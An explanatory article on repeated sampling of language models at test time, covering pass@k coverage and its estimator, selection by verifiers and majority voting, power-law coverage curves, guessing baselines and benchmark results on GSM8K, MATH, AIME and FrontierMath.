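# Sampling many answers at test time: coverage, diversity and choosing the right answer

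## What does it mean to sample many answers and choose one?

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, often gives different answers to the same question. Repeated sampling makes use of that variation. A program asks the model the same question many times, collects the answers and returns one of them. The model gets no further training. The gain comes from extra computation when the model is used, which researchers call test time. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes repeated sampling as the most common way of using that extra computation. The method suits problems with a definite right answer, so most of the research concerns mathematics and programming.

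Sampling many answers and choosing one works only if at least one sampled answer is correct and the program then picks a correct one.

### How one question yields many answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question and the text so far. The software running the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Since each step depends on the text before it, one different token near the start can change the rest of the solution.

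The temperature setting controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, so two runs should give identical output. But *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that the output of commercial model services varies even at temperature zero. People who sample many answers on purpose set the temperature above zero.

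Each complete answer is called a candidate. For a given model and problem, each candidate has probability p of being correct, called the single-attempt success rate. If the candidates are independent, all k of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.1, ten candidates include a correct one about 65% of the time. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems in a test set for which at least one of k candidates is correct.

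Coverage presupposes that someone can recognise the correct candidate. Selection means choosing one without being told which are correct, and it often relies on a verifier, which is anything that judges whether a candidate is correct. For a formal proof, the verifier can be a proof checker, a program that mechanically accepts or rejects each step. For code, it can be a test suite. Where neither exists, another model can judge the candidates, such as a reward model trained to give each one a score. Best-of-n is the method of sampling n candidates and returning the one with the highest score.

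Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, returns the most common final answer and needs no verifier. Suppose seven candidates for an arithmetic problem end in 18, 18, 18, 26, 26, 14 and 9. Majority voting returns 18, even though 18 has fewer than half the votes. If the right answer is 26, the problem counts as covered, but majority voting still gets it wrong. Best-of-n would get it right if the verifier scored one of the two candidates ending in 26 highest.

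### Coverage times choice

The returned answer is always one of the candidates, so it can be correct only on a problem where some candidate is correct. That gives an exact identity:

accuracy = coverage × chance of returning a correct candidate when one is present

Suppose sampling produces at least one correct candidate for 80 of 100 problems, and the program returns a correct answer to 60. Coverage is 0.80, and the second factor, the share of covered problems answered correctly, is 60/80 = 0.75. Accuracy is their product, 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The selection gap, coverage minus accuracy, is 20 percentage points. This gap excludes the 20 uncovered problems, which no selection method could answer correctly because they have no correct candidate.

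A better verifier raises the second factor. If that factor goes from 0.75 to 0.90 and the candidates stay the same, accuracy rises from 60 to 72. More varied samples can raise the first factor. Covering 88 problems instead of 80 would bring accuracy to 66 if the second factor stayed at 0.75. But the second factor would probably fall, because a newly covered problem is likely to be a hard one, with a single correct candidate among many wrong ones. If the program picks correctly on only two of the eight new problems, accuracy is 62 and the second factor falls to about 0.70.

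In *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used models that send each token through a few of many internal sub-networks, and they randomised part of that routing to make the samples more varied. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, coverage with 32 samples rose from 85.4% to 91.9%, and best-of-n accuracy rose from 59.1% to 62.6%. The share of covered questions on which a correct answer was chosen changed little, from 0.69 to 0.68. Accuracy therefore rose only about half as much as coverage, and the selection gap widened by three points.

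The reverse experiment holds the candidates fixed and changes only the choice. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had several inexpensive models write three programs for each of 100 programming problems. One of them, GLM-5, covered 88. The researchers then applied three rules to the same saved programs:

| How the program was chosen | Correct, of 88 covered | Second factor |
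|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 judges its own three programs | 55 | 0.63 |
| The same, but keep the first nonempty program if the judging returns no usable choice | 78 | 0.89 |
| Keep the program that passes most of the example tests in the problem statement | 87 | 0.99 |

GLM-5 solved 66 problems when it answered once, so using three candidates and a judge did worse than a single attempt. In 27 of the 33 covered problems that the first rule lost, the judging stage returned no valid choice. In mathematics, by contrast, all the losses were wrong choices. Another model, Qwen3-Next, covered 38 of 60 problems there but returned only 30 correct answers. It had solved 31 by answering once, so the additional sampling covered seven more problems but returned one fewer correct answer.

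Yang and colleagues describe the identity as elementary accounting, useful because it shows at which step a correct answer was lost. But measuring coverage requires the answer key, so researchers can compute this ceiling only afterwards, and a user never sees it. The identity also assumes that the program returns one of the candidates unaltered, so it doesn't apply to methods that merge several candidates into a new answer. Sampling itself assumes that a failed attempt wastes only computation. An AI agent working in someone's apps may already have changed something by the time its attempt fails, so it can't discard that attempt and sample again.

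### Estimating coverage

Coverage at k can be measured by drawing k candidates per problem and counting the problems where at least one is correct. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because each problem contributes only a one or a zero. Researchers usually reduce the noise by drawing a larger number N of candidates per problem, counting the c correct ones, and calculating how often a random selection of k from the N would include a correct one.

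Say N = 5, c = 2 and k = 2. Five candidates form ten possible pairs. Three are wrong, and those three form three pairs with no correct member. So 7 pairs in 10 contain a success, and the estimate of pass@2 for this problem is 0.7. In general:

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N. In the small case the formula gives 1 − C(3, 2)/C(5, 2) = 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. If fewer than k candidates are wrong, every selection of k includes a correct one, so the estimate is 1. The reported coverage is the average of these estimates over all problems.

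Estimating p as c/N and putting it into 1 − (1 − p)^k is a shortcut that underestimates coverage. In the example it gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, which is lower because the shortcut in effect draws the two candidates with replacement, so it can pick the same failure twice. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the formula, showed that the shortcut's underestimate is consistent and persists slightly even when N is more than five times k. Because the underestimate shrinks as N grows, a laboratory could make its model look better just by drawing more samples.

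The formula has no such bias. In any set of k independent candidates, the probability that every candidate fails is (1 − p)^k. The fraction in the formula is the share of all such sets in which every candidate failed, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues drew 200 candidates per problem to estimate coverage for k up to 100. Researchers still use this estimator, for example in *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on code generation.

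### Where the idea came from

Pass@k predates the formula. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019 to evaluate programs translated from pseudocode. It became widely known through the 2021 paper just described, which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex and a test of 164 short, hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, it produced at least one working program for 70.2%.

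The same paper already showed a selection gap. Codex-S, a further-trained version of the model, reached 77.5% when the unit tests were used to choose from 100 samples. Those tests aren't available when someone uses the model to complete code as they type, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues also tried choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token. This scored 44.5%, better than the 37.7% from a single sample but 33 points below coverage.

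School mathematics has no test suite to run, and later in 2021 Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a model to judge solutions instead, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They collected 8,500 word problems, the dataset now known as GSM8K, and trained one model to write solutions. It wrote 100 for every training problem. The researchers labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, then trained a second model to predict the label. At test time, the first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the program returned the one that the second model scored highest. This improved results about as much as they would have expected from a model 30 times larger. The researchers acknowledged that their labels counted a solution as correct even if it reached the right number through faulty reasoning.

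In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) chose an answer without using a second model. They had the model write out its reasoning 40 times and took the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. They hypothesized that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer more often than mistaken ones do. On GSM8K, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. It needs final answers that a program can compare, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice letters much better than essays.

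Programs can still be compared by what they do, even though two correct ones rarely match line for line. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's system for programming contests, which generated up to a million programs per problem and discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, about 99% of them. It ran the remaining programs on new inputs and grouped those that produced identical outputs. Then it submitted one program from each group, largest group first, up to a limit of ten. Correct programs tend to behave alike, so this is close to a majority vote over behaviour. With a million samples, the system solved 34.2% of the validation problems. Li and colleagues reported the ten-submission score separately from pass@k, which they treated as its upper bound.

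*Large Language Monkeys* by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave the two factors their common names, coverage and precision. Precision here means the ability to identify correct samples, which differs from the term's usual meaning in statistics. The study drew up to 10,000 candidates per problem and found that coverage was still rising. It also sorted tasks by whether an automatic check exists. Where a proof checker or test suite can judge every candidate, added coverage becomes added accuracy more or less directly. This does not happen on mathematics word problems, where the familiar ways of choosing an answer fell far behind coverage. Later work uses other names for precision. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) calls it "aggregation quality", and Yang and colleagues call it "conversion".

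### More answers, or one longer answer

Extra computation can also go into a single answer. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, distinguish parallel methods, which draw independent answers and choose among them, from sequential methods, in which each new piece of work builds on the last. A model works sequentially when it drafts, criticises and rewrites an answer, or when it reasons for longer before answering. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a crude way to force longer reasoning, in which the software blocks the marker that would end the reasoning and adds the word "Wait". Current reasoning models mostly don't need this, because they were trained to produce long chains of reasoning. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, contrasts learned methods of that kind with methods that a user applies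 from outside, such as voting.

Sampling more candidates doesn't change p, the probability that a single answer is correct, but it gives the model more chances to produce a correct one. Longer reasoning is meant to raise p itself. Sampling another candidate also can't remove a correct answer from the collection, whereas a revision can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the net effect of revision. If it corrects a fraction r of wrong answers and spoils a fraction d of right ones, accuracy changes by (1 − p)r − pd. With r at 10% and d at 5%, revision improves accuracy only if the model gets fewer than two thirds of its first answers right.

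In one trial, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of 60 mathematics problems by answering once. One round of criticism and revision raised the score to 48. Generating three candidate answers and having a judge choose one raised it to 52, but cost nearly twice as much as revising. With only 60 problems, differences this small are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Neither approach has clearly better coverage. Independent sampling does poorly on problems where p is tiny, since each attempt starts from scratch. Sequential methods should do better there, but Rance and colleagues found that they tend to get stuck. Across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark, 53.8% of runs settled within four rounds into a set of answers they were unlikely to leave, whether or not it contained a correct one. Switching between two models partway through helped some runs escape, and coverage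 was then 3.3 percentage points higher than with independent sampling using the same amount of computation.

The two approaches can also be used together, and *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) calls them complementary. For example, a model can answer the same question 32 times. Each candidate is a long chain of reasoning with its own final answer, and a program still has to choose among the 32.

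## How does coverage grow as more answers are sampled?

In the formula for a single problem, 1 − (1 − p)^k, each additional sample multiplies the chance that every sample fails by 1 − p. When p is 0.5, each sample halves that chance, and ten samples reduce it to about 0.1%. When p is 0.001, each sample removes only a thousandth of it, and after ten samples it is still 99%.

For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk), so 1/p samples give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 3/p samples give a 95% chance. A problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts therefore needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance, and one that it solves once in ten thousand needs about 30,000.

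### Problems of unequal difficulty

The problems in a benchmark differ in p, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and coverage with k samples is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all of them. Averaging p first and putting the result into the formula greatly overestimates coverage.

Suppose half the problems have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0.001. The average p is about 0.25.

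| Samples per problem (k) | Coverage predicted from the average p | True coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 94% | 50% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 55% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 82% |

Ten samples are enough to solve nearly all the problems in the easy half. All later growth comes from the hard half, and true coverage reaches 94% only after about 2,100 samples.

The shortcut of using the average p overestimates coverage for any mixture of difficulties. At k = 10, raising p from 0 to 0.25 adds 94 points to a problem's chance of being covered, while going from 0.25 to 0.5 adds fewer than six. High success rates on easy problems therefore can't make up for low ones on hard problems. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that the curve based on the average p is an upper bound on coverage, and attributes the shortfall to correlation. Samples for a given problem are independent, but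 when its difficulty is unknown, a failure raises the probability that the problem is hard, and therefore that the next sample will fail too.

### Ten thousand samples per problem

Brown and colleagues measured such curves in 2024, with models that are now old. They used 128 problems from GSM8K, 128 from the harder MATH dataset, 130 math problems written formally for the proof checker Lean, and programming-contest problems from CodeContests. Two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, attempted each of these problems 10,000 times. The fifth task, SWE-bench Lite, requires a model to fix reported bugs in real software. Each attempt is a whole session of reading and editing code, so DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made only 250 per bug.

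Coverage rose on all five tasks. GPT-4o, a stronger model, beat all three models on a single attempt, but each of them surpassed that score when given enough samples. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. This comparison slightly favors repeated sampling, because a bug counted as fixed if any of the 250 patches passed the benchmark's tests, whereas the 43% was achieved with one submitted patch per bug.

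Very small models showed some of the steepest gains. Over 10,000 samples, Google's Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, which Brown and colleagues attribute to a lack of code in the models' training data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered 82.9% of the MATH problems with 100 samples and 98.44% with 10,000, though the accuracy of the best method for choosing an answer rose by less than a percentage point over that range. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the 70-billion-parameter model matched the answer key on all but one GSM8K problem, and the key for that problem was wrong.

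The study also compared a cheap model sampled several times with costly models sampled once, all using the same software for navigating and editing the code on SWE-bench Lite:

| Model | Attempts per bug | Bugs fixed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.70% | $51 |

Five attempts by a cheaper model beat one attempt by a more expensive model at less than a third of the price, provided there is a way to identify which of the five patches works. But the cheaper model isn't always better. For the same amount of computation, the smaller Llama model always had higher coverage than the larger one on the two sets of word problems and the Lean problems, but the larger model almost always had higher coverage on CodeContests.

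Brown and colleagues found that a simple curve fitted most of their results. With both constants written as positive numbers, it is:

coverage ≈ exp(−a · k^(−b))

As k grows, k^(−b) shrinks towards zero and coverage approaches 1. With a = 2 and b = 0.3, coverage is 14% at one sample, 37% at ten, 61% at 100, 78% at 1,000 and 88% at 10,000. The early part of this curve is nearly straight when k is on a logarithmic scale, which is why people often say that coverage grows with the logarithm of the number of samples. The formula's fit was visibly poor in places, especially for the smaller Llama model on the Lean problems. Within a family of models, the curves for a given task had similar shapes and differed mainly in how far they were shifted along the logarithmic scale. Weak and strong models in the same family therefore needed roughly the same multiple of samples to raise coverage from one level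 to another.

### Where the power law comes from

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the fitted curve is surprising. On any one problem, the failure rate falls exponentially, so a fixed number of extra samples always halves it. In the fitted curve, failures fall as a power of k, which is much slower. The researchers reanalyzed the Pythia models' answers to the 128 MATH problems and found that each problem followed its own exponential, while the average over problems followed a power law.

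If p is the chance that one sample solves a problem, then after k samples most problems with p well above 1/k have been solved, and most with p well below 1/k have not. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If some harder problems always remain as 1/k shrinks, this share falls slowly, even though each problem's own chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially.

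For example, if the chance p that one sample solves a problem is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the expected share of problems unsolved after k samples is 1/(k + 1). That share is a tenth after 9 samples, a hundredth after 99 and a thousandth after 999.

The theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues covers the general case. Suppose that close to p = 0 the density of problems is C · p^(b−1), with C and b positive. Then for large k:

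−log(coverage) ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

The gamma function Γ(b) is a constant here, and when coverage is close to 1, the left side almost equals the share of problems still unsolved. They also proved the converse under mild conditions: if coverage follows a power law with exponent b, the density of problems near zero must have this form.

*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation. The unsolved share is the integral over p of (1 − p)^k times the density of problems. Substituting z = pk turns (1 − p)^k into (1 − z/k)^k, which approaches e^(−z) as k grows, and turns p^(b−1) dp into k^(−b) · z^(b−1) dz. The factor k^(−b) comes out of the integral, leaving C times the integral that defines Γ(b).

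The exponent b measures how densely problems cluster near a success rate of zero. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many samples, which is twice as many when b is 1, four times as many when b is 0.5, and sixteen times as many when b is 0.25.

The two-group example above has no such cluster of problems with p near zero, since none has a p below 0.001. Its curve is almost flat between ten and 100 samples and then becomes exponential. A real benchmark has a limited number of problems, so its curve can follow a power law only over some range of k. Eventually only the few hardest problems remain unsolved, and the curve becomes exponential if the model can solve them or flat if it can't.

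### Forecasting coverage from fewer samples

If the spread of p determines the curve, a researcher can estimate that spread from a modest number of samples and calculate coverage at a much larger k. This is difficult because the important problems are the ones with no successes yet. With 100 samples per problem, a p of 0.001 and a p of 0.00001 will both usually produce no correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues count how many problems fall below the smallest success rate that the samples can resolve, and fit a distribution that puts the same share of problems there. On artificial data with a known exponent, their estimate of the exponent had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of both quantities. The straight-line method needed 100 to 10,000 times as much computation to match it.

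Several of the same researchers later found faults in both methods, in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025). The points on a measured coverage curve all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, which ordinary line-fitting ignores. The start of a curve can also mislead. If the share of problems unsolved after k samples is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1, the first term dominates for the first few samples, and a line fitted there predicts a rapid fall. At 1,000 samples the first term has fallen to about 0.1%, but the second still leaves 5% of problems unsolved. The earlier distribution-fitting method sorts success rates into bins of unequal width, which Kazdan and colleagues showed made problems look harder than they were.

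They replaced it with a beta-binomial model, which assumes that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and picks the curve that makes the observed counts most likely. If a problem has no successes in 20 attempts, the model allows for every value of p that could plausibly have produced 20 failures, instead of setting p to 0. The method also gives more attempts to the problems that look hardest, because coverage at k = 1,000 is almost the same whether an easy problem has a p of 0.25 or 0.75. With 10,000 samples in total, its forecasts were closer than the older methods' forecasts to coverage measured with 10,000 samples for every problem.

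This kind of forecast still depends on the assumed shape of the distribution at values of p too small for any success to have been observed. The beta distribution doesn't allow for a group of problems with p exactly zero, so the forecast always climbs towards 100% as k grows. If a model can never solve a tenth of the problems, for example because it lacks some knowledge, the forecast will be wrong at large k however well it fits the early samples.

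### One budget for many problems

Coverage at k assumes the same number of samples for every problem. But someone with a fixed budget for a whole batch may want to solve as many problems as possible, and then it matters which problem gets the next attempt.

In the two-group example, a first attempt at a randomly chosen problem succeeds 25% of the time. If it fails, a second attempt at the same problem has only a 17% chance of success, because the problem is more likely to be in the hard half. After five failures, the chance is 1.6%, so the next attempt is much more likely to succeed on a new randomly chosen problem, where the chance is still 25%.

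Meir and colleagues proved that this holds generally. They compared a policy of staying with each problem until it is solved with one that makes one attempt at a problem and, if it fails, puts the problem at the back of the queue. When the power-law exponent b is below 1, which they describe as the common case for language models, the expected number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite. Under the first policy, the number of problems solved then grows only as the budget to the power b. Under the second, it grows in proportion to the budget as long as the pool of problems is large. No other way of allotting independent attempts does better than the second policy, whatever the mix of difficulties, but that policy needs a verifier to detect when a problem is solved.

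### How much of coverage is guessing?

In mathematics, a final answer that matches the key usually counts as correct even if the reasoning is faulty. A model that is unlikely to reach the right answer by chance in one attempt may therefore be likely to do so at least once in thousands. Many benchmark answers are also easy to guess because they are small whole numbers or simple fractions.

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, tested how many of the 128 MATH problems used by Brown and colleagues could be covered by guessing alone. Their baseline offers the same list for every problem, made up of the k most common answers in the dataset's training problems. With 1,000 answers, the list covered 73% of the problems, while sampling Llama-3-70B-Instruct 1,000 times covered 97%. Combining ten samples from the model with 990 answers from the list covered 91%, so most of the model's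 advantage over the list came from its first ten attempts.

A fixed list of 1,000 answers covered more of the problems than any Pythia model did. This changes how to interpret the 2024 result that Pythia-160M reached 57% coverage with 10,000 samples. The researchers also read ten solutions in which the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, had reached the correct answer, and found faulty reasoning in nine. In one, the model derived 10 = 4x and concluded that x = 5, which happened to be the answer to the question.

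Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline has an advantage, because its 1,000 answers are all different, while 1,000 samples from a model contain many repeats. Comparing a model with the baseline is a fair test of whether high coverage requires any understanding of the question, but a harsh way to rank models. To put models on a common scale, they measured how much of the gap between the baseline's coverage and 100% each model closed. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with 97% coverage against the baseline's 73%, closed (97 − 73)/(100 − 73), or 89%, of the gap.

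The Pythia results also matter for the power law, since Schaeffer and colleagues used those models' answers to MATH problems. Their theorem doesn't depend on why p is small. But if many of the rare successes were lucky guesses, part of the measured curve describes how often a model produces a common answer by chance, and more samples would mostly add more guesses.

Brown and colleagues had checked this themselves, with a more reassuring result. They read 105 solutions to GSM8K problems in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the listed answer, and judged the reasoning sound in 96. They deliberately included hard problems. On those that the model got right at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, one was faulty, and the other three belonged to a problem with an error in its answer key. The two hand checks are compatible because they cover different models and problems. A fairly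 capable model may reason soundly when it does solve a school problem that it usually gets wrong, while a weak model mostly reaches correct answers to competition problems by luck.

Lucky answers also appear on newer tests. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) flagged solutions whose chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply only near the end of the reasoning, a sign that the model may have guessed. It found that such solutions could considerably inflate coverage on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students.

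### Counting only sound reasoning

Reading thousands of solutions by hand is too slow, so Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed having another model judge them. Their measure, CoT-Pass@k (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning before an answer), uses the usual estimator for coverage, but c counts only the candidates whose final answer is correct and whose reasoning the judge approves. The judge reads each solution three times, and Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand. They devised the measure to address the dispute over whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowers coverage.

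The measure is only as good as the judge. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 correct solutions to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese and damaged them in controlled ways. One edit altered a number in the middle of the reasoning and left the final answer alone. Another altered only the final answer. A third put the same wrong answer everywhere the right one had appeared, so that the reasoning seemed to support it. Three judge models then assessed every version, including R1-distill, the 8-billion-parameter model that Wen and colleagues had used. The table gives the share of solutions that each judge approved:

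| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the reasoning altered | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Final answer altered | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

None of the judges measurably noticed the altered number. The two larger judges reacted strongly to a wrong final answer, but less strongly when the reasoning agreed with it, so they were mostly checking whether the reasoning matched the final answer. One objection is that an altered number is a milder fault than a broken argument, and the researchers didn't verify that every altered number affected the later steps. That objection doesn't apply to the last row, where two of the judges approved the solution more often even though more of it was wrong.

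Taşaltı and colleagues also compared the measure with plain coverage at 64 samples. Requiring approved reasoning lowered the score by an average of 19.7 points for models from the Qwen2.5 generation, but by only 4.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The drop was smaller partly because the newer models usually produce dozens of correct candidates for a problem they can solve, and one approved candidate is enough for the problem to count. The judge also approved 95% of the newer models' correct candidates, compared with 62% of the older models'. This may mean the newer models reason better, but the judge overlooks planted errors, so its approval rates can't establish that.

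### Coverage on current models

Recent models have much higher single-attempt success rates, and on many tests a few samples now reach coverage that once took thousands. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, sampled Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 2,048 times on each of the 30 problems in AIME 2026. The model solved 29 of them at least once, and 20 samples per problem were enough to reach 90% of that coverage.

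AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 2% chance of hitting the right answer to a given problem in 20 attempts, and an 87% chance in 2,048. Random guessing therefore can't explain the coverage at 20 samples, but it could explain the last one or two problems solved.

The same caution applies to Song and Zheng's main experiment, which shrank models by removing parts of them. After they removed half of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's experts (internal sub-networks), the model still solved the same 29 problems and needed 22 samples instead of 20 to reach the earlier target. With 80% of the experts removed, it needed 1,319 samples and about 60 times as many tokens. Song and Zheng interpret this as knowledge that survives but becomes harder to reach. Random guessing would reach the target in about 2,000 attempts, so the 80% result is weak evidence that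 the knowledge survives. But damaged models don't guess at random, and when Song and Zheng removed 60% of the model's layers instead, it solved nothing on AIME in 512 attempts per problem.

The permitted length of an answer can affect coverage more than the number of samples. Taşaltı and colleagues ran two small Qwen3.5 models on AIME 2026 with a limit of 16,384 tokens, which cut off 84% to 90% of the solutions before they reached an answer. Coverage with 64 samples was 40%, and raising the limit to 65,536 tokens increased it to 96.7%. The models could solve many of the problems they had failed at the lower limit if they were allowed to finish, so coverage figures are hard to compare unless the limits match.

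Tests whose answers are hard to guess show more clearly where coverage stops growing. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on 290 very difficult mathematics problems, whose answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions. A single run solved 29% of the problems on average, and the 32 runs together solved 46%. The first doubling of the number of runs added 5.4 percentage points and the last added 1.5, so coverage was growing more slowly than the logarithm of the number of samples. Epoch AI estimated that coverage would level off below 50% for GPT-5 and below 70% for all the models then available combined. As a check, it sampled ten of the unsolved problems 100 more times each, and none was solved.

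If a model fails a problem in all of 100 samples, the problem may be impossible for it or just very hard. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The chance p that a single sample is correct is then about one in a thousand, and the model needs 709 samples to have an even chance of success. Some apparent limits of the models may also have been faults in the test, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

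Newer models have passed the estimated limit, which was for the models of October 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected problems. A new model can have a high p on problems where its predecessors had a p near zero. Using more computation within one generation of models can have a similar effect to drawing more samples. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten runs of GPT-5.4 covered 38% of the hardest tier, the same share that the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro scored. These figures predate the corrections.

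Formal proofs remove the problem of lucky answers, because the proof checker examines every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were all unsolved when the test was put together in August 2026. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra made one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 each, and solved two. Further attempts by Epoch AI, with larger budgets and varied set-ups, brought the total to five.

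The successes were very unevenly spread. The model solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. Most of the other problems received two to five attempts each, 172 in all, and none succeeded. With so few attempts, the model could easily fail every time on a problem it would solve 10% of the time, so little can be inferred about how it would do with hundreds of attempts per problem. That many attempts would be expensive. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, and all the attempts together, which solved five problems, cost more than $220,000.

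## Why does majority voting stop improving?

As the number of samples in a majority vote grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer in a single attempt. With enough samples, the vote therefore returns the answer the model is most likely to give. If that answer is wrong, voting fails almost every time, even if the right answer also appears often.

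### Two problems with the same success rate

Suppose a model has two problems, and a single attempt at either has probability 0.30 of being right. On the first problem, there are seven different wrong answers, each with probability 0.10. On the second, one wrong answer has probability 0.40 and three others have probability 0.10 each.

| Samples | At least one right answer, either problem | Vote is right, scattered errors | Vote is right, popular error |
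|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 76% | 29% |
| 100 | almost 100% | over 99% | 11% |
| 400 | almost 100% | almost 100% | under 1% |

Coverage is the same for both problems, but the vote also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. The correct answer wins with 30% of the votes when the errors are scattered, but it loses when a single wrong answer is more common, and extra samples then only make the wrong result more certain.

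A record of which candidates were right or wrong would therefore look the same for both problems. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out that the correctness labels in published sampling data generally aren't enough to calculate how accurate voting would be, because the calculation also depends on which answers match.

The speed at which the vote settles depends on the gap between the two most likely answers. If the gap is γ, the leader's expected margin after K samples is γK votes, while the random variation in that margin grows only with the square root of K. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a guarantee for a problem with m possible answers. The vote returns the most likely one with probability at least:

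1 − (m − 1) · e^(−Kγ²/2)

This guarantee is very loose. For the problem with scattered errors, it gives only 5% at 100 samples, when the true figure is over 99%. But it is right about how the number of samples depends on the gap γ, with half the gap requiring about four times as many. If two answers have probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, the more likely one needs about 16,500 samples to win 95% of the time.

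As the number of samples grows, voting accuracy over a whole benchmark approaches a fixed ceiling, which is the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right.

### The plateau in practice

Brown and colleagues observed the plateau in 2024, in the same experiment where coverage was still rising at 10,000 samples. On the GSM8K and MATH word problems, they tried a plain majority vote and two methods that used a reward model. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. One version of the paper reports that, with such methods, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH rose from 38.7% with 100 samples to 39.8% with 10,000.

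Brown and colleagues explained that majority voting stops improving because each answer's share of the votes stabilises. On some problems, at most 1% of the samples were right. Drawing thousands of samples makes a correct answer likely to appear, which increases coverage, but its share of the votes stays that small.

*When More Sampling Hurts*, published in June 2026 by Yong Yi Bay and Kathleen Yearick, proved this explanation and measured the ceiling on voting accuracy. In the 2024 data, which they reanalysed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually produced a right answer to every GSM8K problem, but majority voting levelled off at 87%. On roughly an eighth of the problems, the model could produce the right answer but voting didn't select it.

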